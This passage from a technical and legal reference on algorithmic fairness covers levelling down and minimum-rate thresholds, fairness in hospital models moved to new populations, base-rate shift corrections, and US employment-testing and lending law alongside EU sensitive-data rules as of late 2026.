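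| Struggling students missed | 56% | 41% | 84% | 73% |

The gap in true positive rates almost disappeared, and the gap in false positive rates narrowed from 16 points to 10, so even a dashboard that tracked equalized odds would have shown progress. But the model missed far more struggling students of both sexes. This part of the argument holds for any model.

The evidence that buying a model causes the problem is much weaker. The study doesn't compare the purchased model with one the researchers could change, and the same mistakes in the code would have done the same damage to a model the college had built itself. The study also left out Cruz and Hardt's linear program, which needs only scores, group labels and past outcomes, all of which the researchers assumed the college had. Buying the platform does limit the college, because its staff can add new features but cannot change the algorithms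 the platform selects. A vendor that supplied only flags would limit the college further.

The exact error rates may not apply elsewhere because they come from one college and a substitute model. McConvey and colleagues had no data on the real system's predictions, so they could not compare the substitute with it. Some students in the records had received support, which may have changed whether they finished.

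### Parity by making a group worse off

The college's results are an example of a wider problem. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that fairness methods often reach parity by levelling down the better-off group without benefiting the other. The example population shows why the usual measures don't detect this.

| Rule | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B | Gap | Accuracy |
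|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for everyone | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 70% |
| Accept only 0.8 in A | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 67% |
| Accept 0.4 and above in B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 67% |

The last two rules have the same gap and the same accuracy, but one takes loans away from people in A who would repay, while the other gives more loans to people in B who would repay.

Levelling down usually happens because it preserves accuracy. Both groups have uncertain cases whose predictions can be reversed with little loss of accuracy, so an optimizer lowers one group's rate while raising the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn and AIF360 and found this pattern in both.

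Mittelstadt and colleagues' main objection concerns settings such as cancer screening. Suppose a tool finds a smaller share of cancers in Black patients than in white patients, and the hospital cannot raise the detection rate for Black patients any further. Lowering the rate for white patients would close the gap, but only by leaving more cancers undetected. Someone who values equality for its own sake could still call this an improvement in one respect. But most theories of justice also give weight to people's welfare, and Mittelstadt and colleagues agree with those theories.

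They accept some exceptions. A college that has long overfunded men's sports may have to cut that budget to pay for women's sports. A temporary loss can also create pressure for change, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing any marriage licences until the state resolved whether its marriage law was valid for same-sex couples.

### Raising the lower rate

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with a minimum rate for every group, which an organisation can reach by setting a separate threshold for each. In the example, group A already meets a minimum true positive rate of 0.8, so only B's threshold has to move, which gives the last rule in the table.

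On the Adult census data, they raised the minimum share of each sex that the model had to predict as having a high income. The women's rate rose until it reached the men's, and then both rose together. The men's rate never fell, but accuracy was lower than under ordinary demographic parity. These results are for the training records, so the rates for new people could differ. *OxonFair* (2024) presents a fairness toolkit that lets users set such minimums. One example requires a true positive rate of at least 0.7 in every group on a set of skin images.

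*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that the proposal leaves open which rate needs a minimum. A higher rate is not always better, since approving more people for loans also means more defaults. At the college, a minimum for predicted success would reduce the number of flags and leave more struggling students without help. The useful minimum there is one on the share of struggling students whom the model flags, which was 56% for domestic students and 44% for international students.

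Half of the corrected reject option's adjustment is enough to raise the lower rate. The college would set the threshold at 0.6 for international students and keep it at 0.5 for domestic students. The model would then find 54% of struggling international students, and no struggling domestic student would lose a flag. Accuracy would fall by about 0.2 points.

This would add about 640 flags and raise the share of students flagged from 18% to 19%, which is within the range that McConvey and colleagues consider realistic for advisers. About 280 of the added students would be struggling, and the rest would be successful students contacted unnecessarily. If the advisers had no time for more students, the added flags would have to be taken from other students. Goethals and colleagues distinguish this kind of loss, which scarcity imposes, from levelling down that a fairness method adds.

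## Hospital models in new populations: whether parity survives

An organisation chooses group thresholds using past records from one population, then applies them to later people, sometimes in another city or country. The adjustment is only reliable if the two populations are alike. Medicine offers good evidence of what happens when they differ, because researchers can test the same model at different hospitals. Models that had parity at the first hospital have often lost it at the next. In theory, equalized odds still holds if only the groups' base rates change, but hospitals usually differ in other ways too.

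### Skin photographs and intensive care

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested two models on new patient populations in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. The first model identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The second uses data from the first 24 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether the stay will last more than three days. They developed it on 17,641 patients from general units and tested it on 10,442 patients from the cardiac units of the same hospital.

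The table shows the largest difference in accuracy between groups, in percentage points. For skin conditions, a prediction counts as correct if the right condition is among the model's top three.

| Model | Groups | Original patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | Age | 1.05 | 12.86 |
| Long stay | Sex | 1 | 2.7 |
| Long stay | Age | About 7 | About 7 |
| Long stay, after post-processing for equalized odds | Age | 0.8 | 11.4 |

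The last row is the most relevant here because it shows how a post-processing adjustment performed on new patients. The adjustment reduced the equalized odds gap almost to zero in the general units but raised it from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units. Adjusting for demographic parity also worked in the general units but slightly widened the gap in the cardiac units.

The unadjusted age gap was about 7 points in both the general and the cardiac units, but patients aged 45 to 64 did worse than others in the general units and better than others in the cardiac units. A correction in their favour would therefore reduce the disparity in the general units and increase it in the cardiac units.

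Schrouff and colleagues also tested what had changed between the sites. For each variable, they reweighted the patients so that its likely causes were equally common in both places, then checked whether the variable still differed. The Colombian patients were older and had different skin conditions even at the same age and sex. Their photographs also differed. Among older women with one common type of growth, for example, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the United States. In intensive care, patients' age, sex, other illnesses and treatments all differed between the units, so in neither setting does a single correction cover all the changes.

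### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

A larger study shows that a small gap between groups at one hospital may be a poor guide to the gap at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models detected three conditions or predicted that an X-ray showed no disease. The researchers compared how often each model missed disease in different groups.

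Ordinary training left large gaps between groups. For an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Training methods that balance the groups or remove information about group membership could close this gap on the Boston data with little loss in overall performance.

Those improvements often did not carry over. For each of 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, the researchers checked whether the models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere. In five combinations, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

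One model trained in California wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate there, with a difference of 0.1 points. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

A hospital choosing a model for use elsewhere should therefore not simply pick the one with the smallest local gap. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and characteristic, Yang and colleagues got smaller gaps on average by picking the model whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, sex or race. A hospital that buys only scores cannot do this. The study also changed how the models were trained instead of adjusting their thresholds, so it is indirect evidence about post-processing.

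### Eleven years of operations

Gaps can also change within one health system. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on operations that the US Department of Veterans Affairs performed in 2013 and tracked the models' predictions until 2023. The records cover 1.74 million operations. The models predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and each outcome had one threshold for all patients.

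Over the decade, the difference in accuracy between women and men grew for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, the difference between Black and white patients also grew.

Davis and colleagues then tried a common form of maintenance, recalibrating the model for the whole population whenever a monitor detected that the probabilities had drifted. This brought the accuracy gap between the sexes back to about its original size for readmission, but only slowed the gap's growth for death. For pneumonia, it had no clear effect on the gap by sex and did not close the gap by race.

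Recalibration even undid one apparent gain in fairness. The gap between men and women in the pneumonia model's calibration had narrowed, but only because calibration had worsened for men. Recalibrating helped men more than women, which made the gap larger than it would have been without the update. Men had 91% of the operations, so an update fitted to all patients mostly fits men. The example shows that updating a model for the average patient can easily help a minority less.

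*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found that a federal readmission model performed poorly in Maryland and Florida as supplied. Retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced the differences between groups, although results still varied widely between hospitals.

Group thresholds can also work well in the health system that sets them. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues adjusted asthma and readmission models for New York City's public hospitals. They decided in advance that the gap between groups had to be below five points, the loss of accuracy below 10% and the change in the number of alerts below 20%. Group thresholds met all three limits, and reject option classification did not. However, the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* points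 out that success on a developer's own test data does not show that the improvement will persist at other institutions.

### When only the base rates change

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) works out which fairness criteria still hold after a simpler change. Suppose a disease becomes more common in one group, but the model's inputs for sick people in that group have the same distribution as before, and so do its inputs for healthy people. The distributions of scores for the sick and for the healthy then stay the same, and only the proportion of sick people changes.

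The true positive rate counts only sick people and the false positive rate counts only healthy ones, so neither changes at a fixed threshold. A rule that satisfied equalized odds or equal opportunity still does. The other rates depend on the mix. If b is a group's base rate, then

share flagged = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

precision = b × TPR / (share flagged)

Suppose the positive outcome in the opening section's example population is a disease, and the positive decision is a flag for treatment. The equalized odds rule from the credit section flags everyone in B who scores 0.4 or more. In A, it flags everyone who scores 0.8 and a random eight ninths of those who score 0.6. Now suppose B's base rate rises from 40% to 70%, while A's stays at 60%.

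| | A | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 0.80 | 32/40 = 0.80 | 56/70 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 18.7/40 = 0.47 | 28/60 = 0.47 | 14/30 = 0.47 |
| Share flagged | 67% | 60% | 70% |
| Precision | 72% | 53% | 80% |
| Risk of disease at a score of 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 70% |

Equalized odds holds exactly, but the scores in B are no longer calibrated, and precision has gone from lower than A's to higher.

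A hospital that had chosen demographic parity would now have a gap. Suppose it flagged 60% of each group, using the same threshold of 0.4 in B and flagging fewer people in A. After the change, it flags 70% of B and still 60% of A, because the share flagged moves by (TPR − FPR) times the change in the base rate, which here is 0.33 × 30 = 10 points.

Demographic parity survives only if these movements are equal in the two groups:

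(change in A's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in A) = (change in B's base rate) × (TPR − FPR in B)

Apart from that coincidence, demographic parity survives only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which makes the flags useless. A more informative model therefore loses parity faster when base rates shift.

### Correcting the probabilities

Asiaee and Aryan propose a three-step repair for demographic parity that needs only the new patients' scores and groups, not their outcomes.

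**Estimate each group's new base rate.** One method solves the formula for the share flagged:

b = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The hospital knows both error rates from its old records and can count the new flags. For B this gives (0.70 − 0.467) / (0.80 − 0.467) = 0.70, the correct base rate. A second method, expectation-maximization, averages the new patients' scores to estimate the base rate, corrects the scores to match that estimate, and repeats. In B the first estimate is 45%, and further rounds move it towards 70%.

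**Correct the probabilities.** By Bayes' rule, each person's odds of having the disease change by the same factor as the group's odds:

new odds = old odds × [new b / (1 − new b)] / [old b / (1 − old b)]

B's odds rise from 0.4/0.6 to 0.7/0.3, a factor of 3.5. Multiplying the odds for each score by 3.5 changes the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.47, 0.70, 0.84 and 0.93, which match the new frequencies.

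**Reset the thresholds.** For each possible share of people to flag, the algorithm finds the threshold in each group that produces it. It then picks the share with the lowest estimated error. In the example this is 70%, which the hospital reaches by flagging scores of 0.6 and above in A and corrected scores of 0.70 and above in B. The gap falls from 10 points to zero and accuracy rises from 70% to 71%. (By coincidence, a threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores gives parity here, so it costs no accuracy.)

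In their main simulation, the two groups swap base rates, from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The equalized odds gap in this table is the sum of the two differences in error rates, not the larger of the two.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 82.7% | 0.106 | 0.029 | 0.144 |
| New thresholds, old probabilities | 81.0% | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
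| New thresholds, corrected probabilities | 81.0% | 0.020 | 0.152 | 0.229 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the new thresholds. The correction lowered the gap by a further 0.003, much less than the variation between runs. This is expected because the correction never changes how people rank within a group, and a hospital needs only that ranking to flag a given share. The corrected probabilities are useful for other purposes, such as estimating the error rate before outcomes are known or telling patients their risk.

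The repair also widened the other two gaps. If only base rates have changed, a hospital that wants equalized odds should keep its thresholds, because equalized odds still holds and resetting the thresholds for demographic parity would break it.

On the Adult census data, with base rates changed to 15% and 40%, the repair reduced the gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In the simulation, about 500 unlabelled records per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05. But Asiaee and Aryan created both shifts by drawing new samples that changed only the base rates, as the repair assumes. The experiments show that the repair works under this assumption, but they don't measure how often the assumption holds in hospitals.

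### What breaks the assumption

The assumption fails when sick or healthy people in a group start to look different to the model, which can happen with new equipment. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, one model for kidney scans performed worse on scans from other manufacturers' machines than on scans from GE machines. If one group of patients more often attends a clinic with the other machines, that group's error rates will change more than other groups'.

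Who counts as sick depends on how diagnoses are recorded. *CardioMeta* (2026) reports a large drop in performance when researchers moved a model of diabetes, hypertension and heart disease from a national health survey to hospital records. The survey used standardized measurements, while the hospital labels depended on what staff had documented. The hospital patients were also older and sicker.

A change in severity is especially troublesome because it can look like a change in the base rate. Suppose B's base rate stays at 40%, but half of the 12 sick people who used to score 0.4 now have a milder form and score 0.2. The true positive rate in B falls from 0.80 to 0.65, and equalized odds no longer holds. The share flagged falls from 60% to 54%, so the formula in the first step gives an estimated base rate of 22%. The repair would then lower everyone's estimated risk in B, although the disease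 is as common as before and the model now misses more cases.

### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital can track the share of people flagged in each group every week using only scores and group labels. To detect a change in error rates, it also needs confirmed outcomes, including those of people the model did not flag. It should record changes in equipment, coding and referral, because each is a reason to check the error rates again. The tests that Schrouff and colleagues used can show which variables have changed, but they need a labelled sample from the new site and may miss changes if that sample is small.

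Because measured gaps also fluctuate by chance, monitoring requires a rule for when to raise an alarm. A common rule, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running total of how far the gap exceeds its usual level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied it to a simulated shift. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested it more thoroughly, on synthetic patients across 16 diseases. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on which patients were sampled than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one hospital's patients may not suit another's.

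They also tried setting new thresholds for each group, which reduced the equalized odds gap in all 48 tests on held-out patients. Recalibrating each group's scores instead improved calibration more but reduced the gap in only 19 tests.

Regulation gives hospitals some reason to monitor their models, but not a dependable one. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test clinical models on outside data. A federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination through clinical decision tools and required compliance by May 2025. In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (2025), La Cava, Cohen and Aysola warn that political uncertainty about the rule's enforcement makes long-term planning difficult.

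### Thresholds set by benefit and harm

One could also object to any use of parity thresholds in medicine, on the grounds that a doctor should treat a patient whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, whatever the patient's group. By the reasoning in the opening section, everyone's threshold is then harm / (harm + benefit), where harm is what treatment does to a healthy person and benefit is what it does for a sick one.

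Parity can then harm the patients it is supposed to help. In the example with its original base rates, if the benefit of treating a sick person equals the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold is 0.5. This threshold treats 20 sick people and 10 healthy ones in B, for a net benefit of 10. The equalized odds rule treats 30 more people in B, 12 sick and 18 healthy, which reduces the net benefit to 4. In A, the net benefit falls slightly, from 30 to 29.3.

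This objection is strong, but it depends on the scores being correct within each group. After B's base rate rises to 70%, someone in B with an old score of 0.4 has a 70% risk, but a common threshold of 0.5 leaves them untreated. To treat everyone whose true risk exceeds 50%, the hospital must set the threshold on the old scores at 0.22 in B and 0.5 in A. Until someone corrects the scores, the clinical principle itself therefore requires separate thresholds.

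The recorded outcome must also be the one that treatment can improve. Roy and colleagues cite a widely used model that predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. It gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. Weighing benefit against harm cannot correct this if it starts from the same scores.

A study of opioid use shows how base rates affect such calculations. Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, moved a model from Stanford's hospitals to the Veterans Health Administration. It predicts which surgical patients will still be getting new opioid prescriptions three to six months later, which was true of 14.7% of patients at Stanford and 34.3% of veterans. They measured net benefit at each threshold t:

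net benefit = (true positives / patients) − [t / (1 − t)] × (false positives / patients)

At Stanford, the model was more useful than treating everyone or no one at thresholds from about 0.1 to 0.5. Among veterans, the range was 0.2 to 0.6. For patients who had taken opioids before surgery, the threshold at which treating everyone stops being worthwhile rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Treating everyone has zero net benefit exactly when the threshold t equals the base rate, so the rise shows that the outcome was more common in that group. Naderalvojoud and colleagues describe the rise as a fairness problem, but it does not show that the model treated the group unfairly.

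Hospitals often set the threshold to suit their staffing. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes an emergency department tool whose developers chose a high threshold to limit alerts per shift, and relied on other rules to find some of the patients it missed. Treatment may still have done patients below such a threshold more good than harm, so it matters which groups they come from.

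Which error to compare between groups depends on what happens after the model flags a patient. Roy and colleagues recommend comparing missed cases for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because each hour of delay in treatment lowers the chance of survival. When a model predicts death in intensive care, false positives can also do serious harm, for example by prompting families to discuss ending treatment too early.

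Groups can still differ in their rates of missed cases when the scores are calibrated and the threshold reflects benefit and harm correctly. The gap may then mean that the scores are less informative for one group, in which case better tests or data would help that group more than a lower threshold. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a protocol for a planned tool for children with diabetes in Oman, combines the two approaches. The researchers will calculate net benefit across a range of thresholds and set separate thresholds only if the groups' rates of missed cases differ by more than 10 percentage points.

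## US employment tests: legal limits on group-specific thresholds

The law may forbid separate thresholds even when they would narrow a gap with little loss of accuracy. The clearest ban applies to US employment tests. Congress passed it in 1991 to end within-group scoring, in which government employment offices ranked job applicants only against members of their own racial group.

### Percentiles within racial groups

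State employment offices used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. In 1981 the US Employment Service, a branch of the Department of Labor, gave the state offices a new system for turning scores into percentiles. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the system in the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989). One chapter, the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, describes the steps:

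1. Combine each applicant's cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor results into five scores, one for each family of jobs.
2. Convert each score to a percentile among black, Hispanic or other workers, depending on the applicant's group.
3. Refer applicants to employers in order of percentile.

In one job family, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 were both at the 70th percentile of their own group. This is the rank-matching described in the law school section, using percentiles. Any percentile cut-off selects about the same share of every group if the applicants resemble the workers whose scores set the percentiles. The committee had doubts about this resemblance because those workers already had jobs.

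Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. The committee warned that employers could easily assume two applicants with the same percentile had the same raw score and would perform equally well. Applicants could also misread the percentile. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article hostile to the practice, describes a man who took the test in Virginia in 1989 and received a handout that explained the percentiles as a comparison with people nationwide.

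### An argument from prediction error

The committee estimated that GATB scores had a correlation of about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation this weak, employers who select by score reject many people who would have done the job well. These mistaken rejections fall mostly on low scorers, so a group with lower average scores has a larger share of its capable applicants rejected.

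The committee illustrated this with 136 working carpenters who took the test. It chose the pass mark and the standard for good work arbitrarily.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed | 60 | 8 |
| Good workers who failed | 11 | 8 |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 | 5 |
| Poor workers who failed | 11 | 24 |
| Base rate (good workers) | 78% | 36% |
| True positive rate | 85% | 50% |
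| False positive rate | 45% | 17% |
| Precision | 87% | 62% |

Half of the good black carpenters failed the test, compared with 15% of the good white ones. Richard Seymour, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, found a similar pattern across 47 jobs and argued that the test underestimated black workers. The committee disagreed, because a black carpenter who passed was less likely to be a good worker than a white carpenter who passed. Across the GATB studies, using a single prediction formula for everyone tended, if anything, to slightly overestimate black workers' performance. The committee attributed the unequal errors to low scores, which would have the same effect in any group.

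It still concluded that the errors of a weak test should not fall more heavily on groups already burdened by discrimination, and recommended continuing some form of score adjustment. This conclusion is a value judgement. An employer who looked at precision instead could use the same table to argue against any adjustment.

### Fairness models from the 1970s

Testing researchers had been debating these criteria since the late 1960s. Under Cleary's 1968 model, a test is fair if people with the same score perform equally well whatever their group, which is close to calibration within groups. Darlington (1971) and Cole (1973) instead required equally good workers to have the same chance of selection, much like equal opportunity. The committee noted that a test can rarely satisfy both conditions, the same conflict that was behind the COMPAS dispute 27 years later.

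Thorndike's 1971 model, which has no exact modern equivalent, requires each group's selection rate to be proportional to its success rate on the job. Course notes for Portland State University's *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* explain that, under this model, a gap of one standard deviation in test scores is fair only if job performance also differs by one standard deviation. The observed difference in performance is only 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

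The models imply adjustments of very different sizes. Suppose one group averages d standard deviations lower on the test, scores and performance are equally spread out in both groups, and the test predicts equally well for both, with correlation r. The lower-scoring group's average performance is then rd lower. Set the other group's averages to zero. In that group, someone who performs at level y has an expected score of ry. In the lower-scoring group, the expected score is

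−d + r(y + rd) = ry − (1 − r²)d

Adding (1 − r²)d to the lower group's scores therefore gives equally good workers in both groups the same expected score. Thorndike's model requires adding only (1 − r)d, which reduces the score gap to the size of the performance gap.

| Model | Share of the score gap to close | With r = 0.3 | In the job family above (gap of 44 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 0 | 0% | 0 points |
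| Thorndike | 1 − r | 70% | 31 points |
| Darlington and Cole | 1 − r² | 91% | 40 points |
| Within-group scoring | 1 | 100% | 44 points |

The GATB predicts job performance so weakly that giving good workers in each group an equal chance of selection requires almost as large an adjustment as equalizing selection rates. If the test's correlation with job performance were 0.8, giving good workers equal chances would require closing only 36% of the gap between the groups' average scores.

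The result depends on the test predicting equally well for both groups, which it does not do for the carpenters. Passing the same share of black carpenters as white ones would mean passing 34 of the 45, although only 16 were good workers.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact is using a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to Justia's summary of the case, the employer required a diploma and tests, and the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose.

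As the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) describes such a case, the plaintiff shows that the practice has a substantial adverse effect on a group, and the employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

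For the first step, the four-fifths rule in federal selection guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016) generally treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The black carpenters' pass rate was 38% of the white carpenters' rate.

Within-group scoring prevented disparate impact by treating people differently according to race. William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of civil rights at the Justice Department, considered it intentional discrimination. Congress banned within-group scoring two years after the committee's report, with almost no opposition from either party. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans changing anyone's result on an employment test, or holding them to a different pass mark, because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same Act wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so employers remained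 responsible for the effects of their tests but could no longer use the most direct way to correct them.

The ban applies whichever group an adjustment favours, and its text makes no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy. If a test predicts differently for two groups, an employer cannot simply correct one group's scores.

Courts have been more flexible about physical tests. Many police forces set different pass marks for men and women. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court considered an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. It held that employers may set different fitness standards for men and women if the standards reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding for both. This reasoning offers little support for adjusting aptitude scores by race.

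### Which methods the ban covers

| Method | How it uses group membership | Position under section 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds (credit scores section) | Recorded group determines the threshold | Banned by the wording |
| Optimal transport by group (law school section) | Recorded group determines the new score | Banned by the wording |
| Attribute-blind adjustment (language-model section) | Guessed group influences the decision | Disputed and untested |
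| One common threshold | Not at all | Allowed, but may cause disparate impact |
| Choosing among equally accurate models | Only when testing the models | Probably allowed, but disputed |

An employer might argue that a model that scores CVs is not an "employment related test", the term in the statute. An opponent could reply that any score used to rank candidates serves the same purpose as a test. The distinction may matter little in practice, because separate thresholds for each race would still be subject to Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment.

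The legal question is harder when a person's group is guessed rather than taken from a record. An employer can argue that the same formula applies to everyone and that nobody's recorded race or sex changes their score. A rejected candidate can reply that adjusting for a guessed group still treats people by group, as the language-model section discusses, and that the developer chose the weights to produce that effect. An employer would take a considerable risk by relying on the law to treat a guessed group differently from a recorded one.

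### Less discriminatory alternatives

An employer can also look for a different model that has a smaller gap under one common threshold. Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose the employer currently uses the model from the opening section's example population and finds an alternative with the results below.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in A and B | 70%, 30% | 60%, 40% |
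| B's rate as a share of A's | 43% | 67% |
| False positives in A and B | 20, 10 | 15, 15 |
| False negatives in A and B | 10, 20 | 15, 15 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The alternative halves the gap without losing accuracy or using anyone's group to make a decision. It still fails the four-fifths rule, but a rejected candidate could cite it as a less discriminatory alternative.

The law on choosing a model this way is less settled than the law on adjusting scores. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion test because white candidates had done much better than others. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Comparing models before scoring any real candidates fits that description. On a stricter reading, choosing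 a model for its effect on racial groups is itself a decision based on race.

If an employer picks the model with the smallest measured gap among hundreds, that gap may be small only by chance on the test records, so the employer should measure it again on new records.

The ban may also force an employer to accept more mistakes or a larger gap between groups, because the employer can only choose among unadjusted models and cannot use the group-specific thresholds that performed so well in Cruz and Hardt's experiment.

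### The position in December 2026

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact in employment (Title VII) | Law, in the statute since 1991 |
| Executive Order 14281 | Federal policy since April 2025, which cannot repeal a statute |
| Federal credit rule that excludes disparate impact | In effect since 21 July 2026, but challenged in two lawsuits |
| New Jersey's disparate-impact rule | Adopted in December 2025, but challenged in court |
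| EU permission to process sensitive data for bias correction | Law, with the current version in force since 27 July 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in hiring and credit scoring | Law, but applicable only from 2 December 2027 |

The executive order commits the US government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It affects what federal agencies enforce, but workers can still sue under Title VII.

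The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, sex, age and other characteristics. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now interprets the Act as excluding disparate impact. It argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other discrimination statutes. The earlier rule, from 1977, was based on reports by congressional committees. In one of these reports, a Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide.

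The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced a challenge by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers on 29 October. It is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

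The rule reduces the legal pressure on lenders to look for less discriminatory models, but separate thresholds for each race remain unlawful because disparate treatment is still illegal in lending. The rule also narrows an exception that came close to allowing group-specific standards. Special purpose credit programmes allowed for-profit lenders to offer credit to a class of people who would otherwise probably be refused or get worse terms, and to require participants to share a characteristic such as race. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), these lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics for this purpose.

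States can go further than federal law. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes a state rule that covers employment, housing and home lending. The lenders say the rule requires businesses in housing and home lending to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists. They argue that race-conscious decisions would be the surest way to avoid liability, and that federal law forbids such decisions. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero reported it on 4 September.

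### Sensitive data in the European Union

Most adjustments in this reference require records of which group each person belongs to, at least for a sample. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally let only the providers of high-risk systems process such data to correct bias. Van Bekkum (2024) analysed this provision in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*.

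The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and the organisations that use them. The processing must be strictly necessary. The European Commission had proposed a looser test, but legislators restored the strict one, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An organisation must also meet these conditions:

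- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- Technical measures protect the data and limit their re-use.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

A bank that sets thresholds by ethnicity would struggle to meet the requirement to delete the data after a correction, because it needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it uses the thresholds. With LinearPost, the bank could delete its sample of recorded groups after setting the weights, but the estimates of each applicant's group may also count as sensitive data. Read literally, the ban on sharing would also stop the bank from sending applicants' ethnicity to the company that supplied the model.

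Article 4a permits the use of data. It does not settle whether treating groups differently is lawful under EU discrimination law.

### Weighting conflicting legal duties

Under EU law, banks' statistical models for credit scoring must have "good predictive power", and lenders must not put protected groups at a particular disadvantage without justification. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, argue that the law cannot require mathematically incompatible criteria, so it must accept a reasonable compromise. Their method, FAIM, calculates a separate set of adjusted scores for each of three criteria: calibration, equal average scores across groups for people with the negative outcome, and the same for people with the positive outcome. It then combines the three sets by optimal transport, using weights the user chooses.

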